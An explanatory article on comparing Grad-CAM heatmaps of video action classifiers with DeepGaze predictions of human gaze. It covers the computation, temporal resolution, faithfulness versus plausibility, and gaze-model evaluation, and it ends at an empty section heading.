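# Comparing Grad-CAM heatmaps of video classifiers with predicted human gaze

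## The two heatmaps and the reasoning that joins them

Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image or video contributed to a neural network's decision. It produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is warm where the contribution was large and cool where it was small. A gaze model, such as DeepGaze, estimates where people would look in the same frames and produces its own heatmap. People who build or study video classifiers sometimes lay one map over the other, and if the warm areas coincide, they say that the network "looks where people look". This informal check requires only a clip and two pieces of software, with no eye tracker or volunteers.

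Suppose the clip shows a person playing a guitar on a small stage. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) presents 400 classes of human action, including playing guitar, with at least 400 YouTube clips of about ten seconds for each. A network trained on that collection labels the clip "playing guitar", and its Grad-CAM heatmap is warm over the body of the guitar and the strumming hand. The gaze model's heatmap is warm over the player's face, with a fainter patch at the hand. The maps overlap at the hand but differ at the face. It is harder than the overlay suggests to decide whether this counts as good agreement and what good agreement would prove.

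Grad-CAM produces an attribution map, which scores each place in the input by its contribution to the network's output. The gaze model produces a predicted gaze map, used in place of a gaze map, which is a smoothed density of the places where recorded viewers rested their eyes. Few studies pair Grad-CAM with predicted gaze on video, so much of the relevant evidence comes from studies that use still images, recorded gaze, or both.

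### From a clip to a class score

A video classifier takes a short run of frames and returns a number for every action on its list. Many classifiers do this by convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the kernel's pattern. These sums form a feature map, which is the grid of activations that one channel of a network layer produces. Each layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own kernels to those. Early layers respond to edges and colours, while late layers respond to whole parts of objects.

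A video classifier also has to handle time. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that a flat kernel applied to a stack of frames merges them into a single image, so the order of events is lost after one layer. Their network, C3D, took 16-frame clips and used kernels three pixels high, three pixels wide and three frames deep. These kernels also slide along the time axis, so their output keeps a time axis. They can respond to the stroke of the guitarist's hand, which no single frame contains. In the team's tests, networks whose kernels covered one frame at a time recognised actions markedly less well. Later designs often split the operation into a spatial step followed by a temporal one, which improves accuracy according to *Enhancing Video Understanding* (2025), a review of the field.

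The last layers condense the feature maps into a class score for each action, which is the network's output for that class before it is converted to a probability. One way to find out what the score for "playing guitar" depended on is to cover parts of the input and see how the score changes. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this by moving a small grey square across a photograph and plotting the drop in the score at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. This method takes hundreds of runs for one image. A quicker method uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if a value inside the network changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

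Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by such gradients and adds them up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*, already used the language of human looking when they described the resulting heatmap as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision".

### Where people look

Human vision is sharp only at the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so people move their eyes in rapid jumps, called saccades, several times a second. Between saccades the eye pauses on one place, and each pause is called a fixation. An eye tracker records the fixations, and smoothing them over the frame gives the gaze map.

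Where people look depends on what they are trying to do. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reviews experiments in which an instruction, such as guessing the age of a person in a picture, changed where people looked. Gaze prediction usually concerns free viewing, in which people get no instruction. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016), in *DeepGaze II*, built a model that gives each location in a still image a probability of drawing a fixation. The classifier in the guitar example had the task of naming the action, while most of the viewers whose habits a gaze model reproduces had no task.

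Looking at a place also differs from attending to it. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* recounts a nineteenth-century experiment in which Hermann von Helmholtz kept his eyes on a pinhole of light in a dark room and found that he could still select a region away from it. Psychologists call this covert attention, while overt attention moves the eyes. Lindsay describes the standard modern test, in which people stare at a central point and a cue indicates where in the periphery to expect something. They do better when the cue is right than when it is wrong. *Microsaccades and covert attention* concludes that ordinary gaze tracking cannot reveal whether an observer is attending somewhere else. A viewer whose eyes are on the guitarist's face may be taking in the strumming hand or the stage, but the gaze map will show only the face, so what the viewer used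 has to be inferred.

### "Saliency" and "attention"

The term "saliency map" often means different things in vision science and neural network research. In vision science, a salient region is one that catches the eye, and early saliency maps computed such regions from edges, colour and contrast. Kümmerer and colleagues call the prediction of fixations "saliency prediction", but note that some researchers use "saliency" to mean visibility or contrast, whether or not anybody looks. In neural network research, a saliency or salience map is usually an attribution map, and Bau uses the term that way. A paper that "compares saliency maps" may therefore compare gaze models with one another, attribution methods with one another, or one kind of map with the other.

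The term "attention" is worse because it means different things in people and in transformers, a type of network now common for both language and vision. In people it is a faculty, which Lindsay defines as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a transformer it is a set of internal weights that determine how much each piece of the input contributes to the updated representation of every other piece. Lindsay finds that this self-attention resembles biological attention less than earlier attention mechanisms did, since nothing in it clearly corresponds to control by the needs of a task. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*.

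The third usage is loose and the most misleading here, because it treats any heatmap as a picture of attention. *Integrating Human Gaze into Attention for Egocentric Activity Recognition* (2020) applies Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to a video network, treats the warm areas as "attended locations", and reports that the baseline network is sometimes "distracted" by objects in the background. Distraction implies that the network was trying to attend to something else. But the heatmap estimates how much each region contributed to a class score, and those background objects may have been good evidence for the class.

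### Why researchers want the check

The worry about backgrounds is still well founded. People play basketball on basketball courts, so a network can learn to recognise the court and ignore the play. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how well actions could be identified from the scene alone in UCF-101, a collection of clips of 101 actions. They added a simple classifier to a network trained to recognise places, and it got 59.7% of the actions right, compared with 1% for guessing. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested action classifiers on videos that set a person performing one action against the background of another. A standard video classifier named the background's action 26% of the time and the person's 12%.

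Heatmaps seem to show the habit. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran Grad-CAM on a video transformer for the class "playing tennis". In one clip the warm area followed the moving rackets, while in another it covered the court and left out the players. Viewers could be expected to watch the players, so a gaze map offers a standard for telling these cases apart without anyone inspecting each clip.

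The standard is rough, because the scene is often legitimate evidence. When Zhou and colleagues cut the background away and trained a classifier on the segmented people alone, its accuracy on a 50-class set of ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Choi and colleagues open their paper with four videos in which a block hides the actor, and the reader can still easily guess the action. People use backgrounds too, though they may not need to look at them for long.

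The other motive is trust. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers the explanations of two image classifiers that had given the same correct answer, and asked which classifier seemed more reliable. The workers' ratings averaged 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older method, on a scale where 0 meant no difference and 2 meant the more accurate classifier was clearly more reliable. The same paper describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses that was only 82% accurate on its test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training images were unbalanced, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network reached 90%. In both cases, people judged the heatmaps by their own sense of what should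 matter. A gaze map replaces that personal standard with one that a computer can use to score the heatmaps.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for confusing two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. A heatmap is faithful if its warm areas are the ones the network's output depends on, and plausible if those areas look reasonable to a human observer.

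Jacovi and Goldberg write about language models, but their examples apply here too. In one, a system has an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect how the model reached its answer. In another, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, it does more harm because it is convincing.

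They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject labels supplied by people, since these encode what the model *should* have relied on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble highlights made by people. An agreement score, meaning any number for how alike two heatmaps are, makes much the same comparison when one of the maps is a gaze map. Even as a measure of plausibility it is indirect, because the viewers only looked and never marked what they found important.

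Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because a model's reasoning cannot be inspected directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

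### Two conclusions from one overlap

When the maps coincide, people tend to conclude either that the network perceives the scene as humans do or that the heatmap is a good explanation. The first is a claim about the network and the second about the method that explains it.

The claim about the network goes back to the original Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps from a network that answers questions about pictures with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions. Across 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. They took this modest figure as a sign that the network was surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) recorded the gaze of 45 people looking at photographs. A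 network whose units cover image areas modelled on those of the human visual system agreed with the gaze better than a standard network did. They interpreted this as a similarity in spatial priorities, but noted that it need not mean a similarity in brain activity.

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) use recorded gaze to judge several explanation methods for image transformers, including Grad-CAM. A method scores higher the more closely its heatmaps match the gaze. They call this match plausibility, report faithfulness separately, and consider the two equally important, since an explanation that is not strictly faithful may still help the person reading it.

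Van Dyck and colleagues compared attribution maps with gaze across different networks, using the same explanation method throughout, whereas Ayyar and colleagues compared several methods on a single network. One Grad-CAM map from one classifier on one guitar clip allows neither comparison. If the map agrees poorly with gaze, the network may have relied on the stage, or it may have relied on the strumming hand while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region.

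High agreement is also hard to interpret. An attribution method that simply highlighted whatever moves would match human gaze fairly well on the guitar clip for any network, even one that had learned nothing. Conversely, if a network really does rely on the stage, a heatmap that highlights the stage explains it very well but scores very poorly on agreement with gaze. Overlap is evidence that the network works as people do only if we assume the heatmap is faithful, and evidence that the heatmap is faithful only if we assume the network relies on what people look at, so drawing both conclusions from the same overlap is circular. Using a predicted gaze map adds the assumption that the gaze model is right about where viewers of this clip would have looked.

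## How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for a video network

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for still images, and the video version adds one axis to the same calculation.

### The calculation for a still image

The analyst first picks a class and a layer. The network processes the image once, and a backward pass then computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each feature map to get one weight for that map. The weight is positive if a stronger response in the map would raise the class score and negative if it would lower it. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets any negative total to zero. Finally, it enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

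In symbols, let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$, let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the map. The weight of channel $k$ and the value of the heatmap at each cell are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The calculation uses the class score rather than the probability, because the probability also falls whenever a rival class's score rises. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and reasoned that cells with negative totals probably belong to something else in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and located objects less well. The averaging step discards how a channel's importance varies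 from place to place, which is one reason to test whether the finished map is right.

The map depends on the class as well as the image. In Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlighted the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer". The maps are also coarse. In the two older image networks they used most, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so any finer detail in the overlay comes from enlarging the map.

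### Adding time

In a video network such as C3D, each feature map is a stack of grids, one for each time step that remains in the layer. Grad-CAM can treat time as a third axis. With $t$ for the time step and $T$ for the number of time steps, the formula becomes

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{TZ}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{tij}}, \qquad L^c_{tij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{tij}\Big).$$

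Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, used a version that averages over space only, so that each channel has a separate weight at each time step:

$$\alpha^c_{kt} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{tij}}.$$

As a small example of the arithmetic, suppose a clip has two frames of two cells each, with a guitarist in the left cell and a drummer in the right. Channel 1 responds to guitar strings and channel 2 to drumsticks. For the class "playing guitar", channel 1 has a weight of 1. Channel 2 has a weight of −0.5, because a stronger response to drumsticks would lower the guitar score.

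| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap | Rescaled frame by frame | Rescaled over the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Frame 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The heatmap is (4, 0) in frame 1 and (2, 0) in frame 2, so frame 2 has half as much evidence for the class as frame 1. Before colouring a map, software usually rescales it so that the largest value is 1. If it rescales each frame separately, both frames become (1, 0) and the guitar looks equally important in both. Dividing by the largest value in the whole clip preserves the difference. Setting negative values to zero also hides evidence against the class. In frame 2, the drumsticks counted against the class as strongly as the guitar counted for it, but the finished map shows only the guitar.

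The two ways of averaging can also give different maps. Suppose the gradients of channel 2 average −0.5 in frame 1 and +0.5 in frame 2. Averaged over the whole clip, they cancel, so the channel has no weight and the map is still (4, 0) in frame 1 and (2, 0) in frame 2. With a separate weight for each time step, frame 2 becomes (2, 2), which gives the drummer the same value as the guitarist. Two analysts could therefore both report a Grad-CAM map of this clip, but only one map would highlight the drummer.

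### Layer, class and scale

Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layer because late layers respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and retain their locations. They found that the shallower the layer, the worse its map was at telling classes apart. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to the popular software library pytorch-grad-cam, lists the usual late layer for each common network. Users who are unsure which layer to choose can also use the library to average the maps from several layers, although the result no longer describes any one of them.

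Grad-CAM maps from a late layer can be uninformative for video. *Insights from Visual Cognition* (2026), which presents a new action classifier, includes last-layer maps for Video Swin, the transformer in which Saha and colleagues found heat on the tennis court. It reports that Video Swin's heat stayed in the middle of the frame whether the object or the camera moved, while the new classifier's heat followed the motion. The comparison covers two scenes, which the paper's team chose to demonstrate its classifier. The maps also don't show whether Video Swin did not use the motion or had already merged the relevant positions by its last layer.

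The choice of class matters most when the network is wrong. If it labels the guitar clip "playing bass guitar", a map for that class shows what supported the mistake, while a map for "playing guitar" shows the evidence for the right answer. The Grad-CAM code in MMAction2, a widely used video toolkit, computes the map for the predicted class unless the user asks for the true one (*Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*). Anyone who compares such maps with gaze over many clips should therefore say which class the maps are for, or leave out the misclassified clips.

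That toolkit also draws a heatmap for every crop. At test time, many video networks classify several short clips from one video, with several crops of each clip, and average the scores. Ten clips with three crops each produce thirty sets of heatmaps for a single decision, and the user has to choose among them or combine them.

There is no settled convention for scaling the maps. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains video networks for diagnosing depression, scales its attribution maps over the whole clip and sets the range to include 98% of the values, so that a few extreme cells cannot make everything else look cold. In *SoccerLens*, Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026) calculate the importance of places and of frames separately. They rescale each frame's map to run from 0 to 1, then multiply it by the frame's weight, which is 1 for the most important frame and less for the others. In the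 guitar example, a weight of 0.5 for frame 2 would turn its (1, 0) back into (0.5, 0). They warn that rescaling after the multiplication would suppress the differences between frames.

### Few time steps, many frames

Most video networks shrink the time axis along with the picture. *SWAG-V* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of the last grid in several of them. For R(2+1)D, a network that alternates spatial and temporal convolutions, it is 7 by 7 cells and 2 time steps. The clips in the paper's tests had 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, so 98 values must cover 200,704 pixels. Each cell covers a block 16 pixels high, 16 wide and 8 frames long.

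One time step of a Grad-CAM heatmap can cover several video frames, so a strumming hand may move up and down several times while its cell in the heatmap stays the same. In 2021 Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, left Grad-CAM on R(2+1)D out of a test of finding the right moment in a video because it produced only two different maps for 16 frames. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, enlarged Grad-CAM maps from 4 by 4 cells and a single time step, so every frame of the clip shared one map. If software blends one time step into the next, the blending itself makes the heat seem to move across the frames. A gaze model can produce a new map for every frame, so some of the disagreement between its maps and Grad-CAM's comes from the size of the Grad-CAM grid.

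Mänttäri and colleagues altered I3D, a 3D convolutional network, to get heatmaps with finer time steps. The standard version reduces 16 frames to 2 time steps. They made it skip fewer frames in two early layers, which left 8 steps, and trained it from scratch. Their heatmaps therefore describe a slightly different network from the standard I3D.

In a network with two pathways, Grad-CAM gives a map for each pathway, and the maps can have different time steps. SlowFast, for instance, processes a few frames in one pathway to capture appearance and many frames in the other to capture motion. Other designs pair the ordinary frames with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. An analyst who shows only one map leaves out part of the evidence behind the decision. Hartley and colleagues tested only the spatial stream, so their results do not cover evidence from a motion stream.

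### Transformers

A video transformer cuts the clip into small blocks and represents each block by a list of numbers, called a token. To use Grad-CAM, the software puts the tokens back in their places in the clip and treats each position in a token's list as a channel. The rest of the calculation is the same, but the choice of layer needs more care.

Many transformers classify from an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from all the others. After the last block, the network uses only the class token, so the other tokens can no longer affect the score. Their gradients are zero, and so is the heatmap. MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, the manual of an image toolkit, therefore warns against using the output of the last attention block in such networks. The usual remedy is to use a layer before the tokens mix for the last time. *TraCE* (2026), a method that explains video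 classifiers through concepts, takes its Grad-CAM maps from block 9 of the transformer VideoMAE-B and block 38 of the larger InternVideo2. It uses the maps only as illustrations, not in its numerical comparisons.

Other methods use the transformer's attention weights. *Emoception* (2026), which predicts changes in video game players' arousal from game footage, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. Each token in its network covers a patch over several consecutive frames, so the software copies one map to all of those frames. Elsharkawi and colleagues also multiply attention by gradients, keep the positive part and accumulate it from layer to layer, with separate calculations for space and time.

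One study applied Grad-CAM to 200 soccer clips in which annotators had drawn boxes around relevant things, such as a referee holding up a card. Of the two specialised soccer networks, the one that classified 66.0% of the events correctly had 37.0% of its heat inside the boxes, and the one that classified 62.5% correctly had 39.2%. The gap is small, but it goes against the expectation that a better classifier must have more of its heat on the things people consider relevant.

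### Methods designed for video

Extending Grad-CAM along the time axis is still a common strategy, according to the literature review in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026). Since 2019, researchers have also developed methods that address or avoid Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

*Saliency Tubes* (2019) weights the network's last feature maps by the connection weights from each channel to the chosen class, rather than by gradients. It then drops the channels with small weights and enlarges the result in space and time by smooth interpolation. The method needs a network with only one linear layer after the feature maps. If the feature maps are averaged before that layer, the gradients equal the connection weights multiplied by a constant, so Grad-CAM should give almost the same map. Consistent with this, Hartley and colleagues found that the two methods had identical scores on R(2+1)D in a test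 that removes or restores the warmest pixels first. In one example from *Saliency Tubes*, the heat stayed where a door had been after the door left the frame.

SWAG-V, proposed by Hartley and colleagues, starts from gradients at the level of single pixels, which are detailed but look like noise. It groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into about 120 regions in space and time, and gives each region the average gradient of its pixels. These regions can follow a moving leg, unlike the cells of a 7 by 7 grid. To compare the methods, the team drew a box around the warm area in each frame and counted a clip as a failure if the box overlapped poorly with a box around the person acting. On R(2+1)D, Grad-CAM failed in 85% to 87% of the clips and SWAG-V in 70% to 73%. This tests whether a heatmap locates the actor, but the network may have relied on something else.

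Perturbation methods alter the clip and measure how the class score changes. Li and colleagues search for the smallest part of a video that keeps the class score high when everything else is blurred. Their first version, EP-3D, tended to keep regions in the first and last frames, so they added a penalty that favours compact regions lasting several frames and called the result STEP. Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals and work on any design, but they are slow. Hartley and colleagues timed EP-3D at about two minutes per R(2+1)D clip, compared with 0.15 seconds for Grad-CAM.

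Occlusion extends the grey-square test to video. A fixed square covers the guitarist's hand in one frame and the wall behind it in the next, so in 2023 Uchiyama and colleagues moved the square along with the optical flow to keep it on the same object throughout the clip. They also joined squares that move together, since these probably cover parts of one object. With 196 starting positions, their method took 0.73 seconds to produce a map, compared with 18.7 seconds for STEP and 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM.

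Newer network designs distort heatmaps in new ways. VideoMamba, a state-space model, processes tokens in sequence and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Its classifier reads the summary after the network has gone through the clip in reverse, ending with the first frame. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) examined 300 Kinetics clips with Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell by its own gradient. Layer-CAM gave the first of the 16 frames the highest importance in 86.7% of the clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Their own method, READ, splits the running summary into the contributions of single tokens and needs no backpropagation. It ranked the first frame highest in 28.0% of the clips.

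Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the preference to the order of the scan. A network may also depend more on what it processed last, in which case the preference would partly reflect what the network relies on. Either way, a bright first frame in the guitar clip would be poor evidence that the most informative strum came at the start.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks compared

Mänttäri and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out whether I3D relies on different things than a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the frames in order and updates an internal memory at each one. They trained both on Something-Something, a video dataset whose 174 classes name manipulations, such as moving something up, regardless of the object. Both networks depended on the order of events, since playing the clips backwards cut the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.43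 to 0.09 for I3D and from 0.23 to 0.05 for the recurrent network.

The team then made heatmaps for 1,575 clips from eleven classes on which the two networks performed similarly. I3D's heatmaps averaged 1.6 warm patches per frame, 54 pixels from the centre. The recurrent network's heatmaps averaged 3.6 smaller patches, 97 pixels from the centre. I3D's heat was often in the middle of the frame before anything moved, and in one clip it remained after the object had gone. The recurrent network's heatmaps typically showed little heat until the action began, then separate patches on the hands and objects.

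A second test used an algorithm to find the short run of frames where freezing the picture would lower the class score most. The run averaged 6.2 of the 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the recurrent network. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that I3D compresses the clip into a few high-level events, so disturbing one of them lowers the score a lot, while the recurrent network passes on information from every frame. I3D's heatmaps also stayed warm through frames that the algorithm did not need to freeze, so a warm area in a frame is weak evidence that the frame mattered.

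Besides handling time differently, I3D had over nine times as many parameters as the recurrent network and was much more accurate overall. The number of patches also depends on the grid. On a second, simpler collection of clips, the recurrent network had 32.6 patches per frame and I3D had 1.1. But the recurrent network had one layer fewer on these clips and so shrank the picture less, which may account for part of the gap.

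Li and colleagues found a similar contrast without using Grad-CAM. Their method had to preserve 6.4% of a kitchen video to keep the class score from falling for R(2+1)D, and 15.7% for a recurrent network. On a set of sports and other actions, the shares were 17.0% and 28.0%. Grad-CAM and this method both indicate that the recurrent networks used more of the clip. A result about how well I3D matches human gaze would not apply to a recurrent network trained on the same videos.

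### Motion or appearance

A heatmap shows where the network drew on the video, but not whether it used appearance or motion there. Saha and colleagues point out that picking up an object and putting it down can involve the same frames in opposite order, so heatmaps could highlight the same places for opposite actions. To separate motion from appearance, they adapted a method for testing concepts. The method takes examples of a concept, such as a tennis racket, and finds the direction in a layer's activations that distinguishes them from other examples. It then measures how often moving the activations in that direction would raise the class score.

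Researchers made two versions of each concept for the class "playing tennis". One was a still picture repeated to fill a clip, and the other was a moving crop that followed the racket, the ball or the player. In the early layers of Video Swin, the still versions were hard to tell apart from random concepts. In direct comparisons of the two versions of a concept, the moving one dominated in most layers, and in the last layer only the moving one counted. The evidence comes from 30 clips of a single class, but it suggests that when a heatmap highlights a racket, the network may be responding mainly to the swing.

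## How DeepGaze predicts gaze and how well it does on video

DeepGaze is a family of gaze models developed since 2014, mainly by researchers at the University of Tübingen. Most of them predict where people look in photographs, so the simplest way to use one on a clip is to run it on each frame separately. This reduces accuracy a little on some videos and a lot on others, including clips of people performing actions.

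### From object features to predicted gaze

Collections of recorded gaze usually cover only a few thousand images, which is very few for training a large vision network from scratch. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) avoided this problem by reusing features from a network already trained to recognise objects. Kümmerer and colleagues kept this approach in DeepGaze II.

DeepGaze II passes the image through VGG-19, an object-recognition network, and takes 2,560 feature maps from its last block of convolutional layers. Training does not change VGG-19. A much smaller network, the readout, then turns the 2,560 values at each location into a single score. Its kernels are one cell wide, so the score depends only on the features at that location. The readout can learn that features typical of faces attract the eye, but not how to detect new patterns.

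The model blurs the grid of scores, which smooths the prediction, and adds the logarithm of the centre bias, in the form of a density that is the same for every image. Finally, a function called the softmax makes all the values positive and scales them to add up to 1, which gives a probability density. If $S(x,y)$ is the blurred score and $b(x,y)$ is the centre-bias density, the predicted density is

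$$p(x,y) = \frac{b(x,y)\,e^{S(x,y)}}{\sum_{x',y'} b(x',y')\,e^{S(x',y')}}.$$

Adding the logarithm of the centre bias before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying by the centre bias. Suppose the guitarist's face is near the middle of the frame and the strumming hand is nearer the edge, where the centre bias is a third as dense. If the readout gives both places the same score, the finished map is still three times as high at the face. The strength of the centre bias varies with the task and the collection of images, so the model lets users replace or remove it. Two analysts can therefore get different maps from the same model and frame.

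Training adjusts the readout and the width of the blur to maximise the predicted density where people fixated. DeepGaze II was trained first on SALICON, a set of 10,000 images with mouse positions as a substitute for eye-tracked fixations. People explored a blurred version of each image with a mouse that sharpened the area around the pointer. The model was then trained on MIT1003, which contains 1,003 photographs that 15 people viewed for three seconds each. Action classifiers are also trained to recognise things, so some of their agreement with DeepGaze may come from similar features.

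### Bits per fixation

DeepGaze II outputs a probability density, so researchers can score it by its density at the places where people looked. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of that density over all recorded fixations. The unit is bits per fixation when the logarithm is base 2, and researchers usually report the score relative to a uniform map, which scores zero.

A map can beat the uniform one just by being warm in the middle. Information gain removes this advantage by comparing the model with the centre bias instead:

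$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(x_i,y_i \mid I_i)}{b(x_i,y_i)},$$

where fixation $i$ landed at $(x_i,y_i)$ in image $I_i$. If the model gives a fixated point four times the centre-bias density, that fixation gains 2 bits. An equal density gains nothing, and half the density loses 1 bit. Suppose a viewer fixates the guitarist's face, the strumming hand and the stage floor, and the model gives these points four times, one times and half the centre-bias density. The average gain is (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or a third of a bit per fixation. Confident mistakes are expensive. A fixated point that gets 1/64 of the centre-bias density loses 6 bits, which cancels three gains of 2 bits.

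*Deep Gaze I* explains the unit in terms of data storage. If a model has an information gain of 1 bit, a code based on its predictions needs one bit less per fixation on average than a code based on the centre bias.

People don't all look at the same places, so no single map can predict every fixation. Researchers therefore report a model's information gain as a share of the human ceiling, which they estimate mainly from how well other viewers' gaze predicts a held-out viewer's. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, found that the best models of the time captured only a third of the attainable gain. DeepGaze I reached 56%, and DeepGaze II reached 87% on 463 photographs from MIT1003. Some of DeepGaze II's worst predictions involved writing, such as a faint logo on a bakery window that people looked at and the model missed.

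### DeepGaze IIE and DeepGaze III

*DeepGaze IIE* (Linardos, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced VGG-19 with newer object-recognition networks. Better object recognition improved gaze prediction only up to a point, but different networks made different mistakes, so DeepGaze IIE averages the predicted densities from four networks, with three separately trained readouts for each. It captured 93% of the attainable gain on MIT1003, compared with 78% for DeepGaze II. The 78% is lower than the earlier 87% because it comes from a different evaluation, so percentages are best compared within a single paper.

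The averaging also made the model less overconfident. Linardos and colleagues divided each predicted map into areas that should have received equal numbers of fixations, then counted the actual fixations in each. Models based on a single network did fairly well on MIT1003, but on two collections they had not been trained on, their warmest areas received far fewer fixations than predicted. DeepGaze IIE was close to correct on both. Frames from online videos also differ from the photographs these models were trained on, which is a reason to prefer DeepGaze IIE to DeepGaze II, although these tests used only still images.

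*DeepGaze III* (Kümmerer, Bethge and Wallis, 2022) predicts the next fixation rather than the overall distribution of fixations. It takes the image and up to four of the viewer's most recent fixations, including the current one, and produces a new density after every eye movement. On MIT1003 it scored 2.442 bits per fixation relative to a uniform map, compared with 1.945 for a version without the viewer's fixation history. The full model also beat the ceiling for a single map, 2.120 bits, because a single map cannot change as the eye moves.

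A clip that no one has viewed has no fixation history, so an analyst overlaying heatmaps on it can either generate artificial sequences of fixations with DeepGaze III and pool them, or use the version without history. Either way, the heatmap leaves out the order of the fixations, which can matter more than the image. On CAT2000, which includes cartoons and line drawings as well as photographs, a version given only the fixation history scored 2.880 bits, while a version given only the image scored 1.803.

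### Frame by frame on a clip

An image model given one frame of the guitar clip has no information about what is moving, what has just appeared or where viewers were already looking. It also does not account for reaction time, so its prediction may shift to a new object before viewers could have looked at it.

*Measuring the Importance of Temporal Features in Video Saliency* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepGaze MR ("mean readout") as a static baseline to show how well appearance alone could predict gaze. The model runs VGG-19 separately on the 16 most recent frames (about half a second at 30 frames per second) and averages the features before the readout. Averaging allows for viewers' slow reactions but discards the order of the frames, so playing them in reverse would give the same map.

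LEDOV is a collection of 538 short videos with gaze from 32 viewers. On these videos, DeepGaze II, run frame by frame, captured 61% to 63% of the attainable gain, and DeepGaze MR captured about 75%. DeepGaze MR also outperformed five recent models designed for video. Tangemann and colleagues examined the static baseline's worst failures and found clear effects of time on gaze, though these were rare in LEDOV. When a child fed a giraffe, people looked at the point where the hand met the mouth. Text that suddenly appeared drew almost everyone's gaze, and viewers of a swinging gymnast watched the torso rather than the hands or arms. The video models also failed in these cases.

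On DIEM, a set of 84 longer videos with many cuts, DeepGaze II and DeepGaze MR captured only 44% and 43%. After a cut, DeepGaze MR mixes features from the old and new shots, which may be why averaging no longer helped. *Isolating the Role of Temporal Information in Video Saliency* compares two versions of a newer model that differ only in whether they combine information across frames. Combining frames improved predictions by 0.20 bits on LEDOV but worsened them by 0.07 bits on DIEM, which the paper attributes to cuts and fast zooms.

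### A test on action clips

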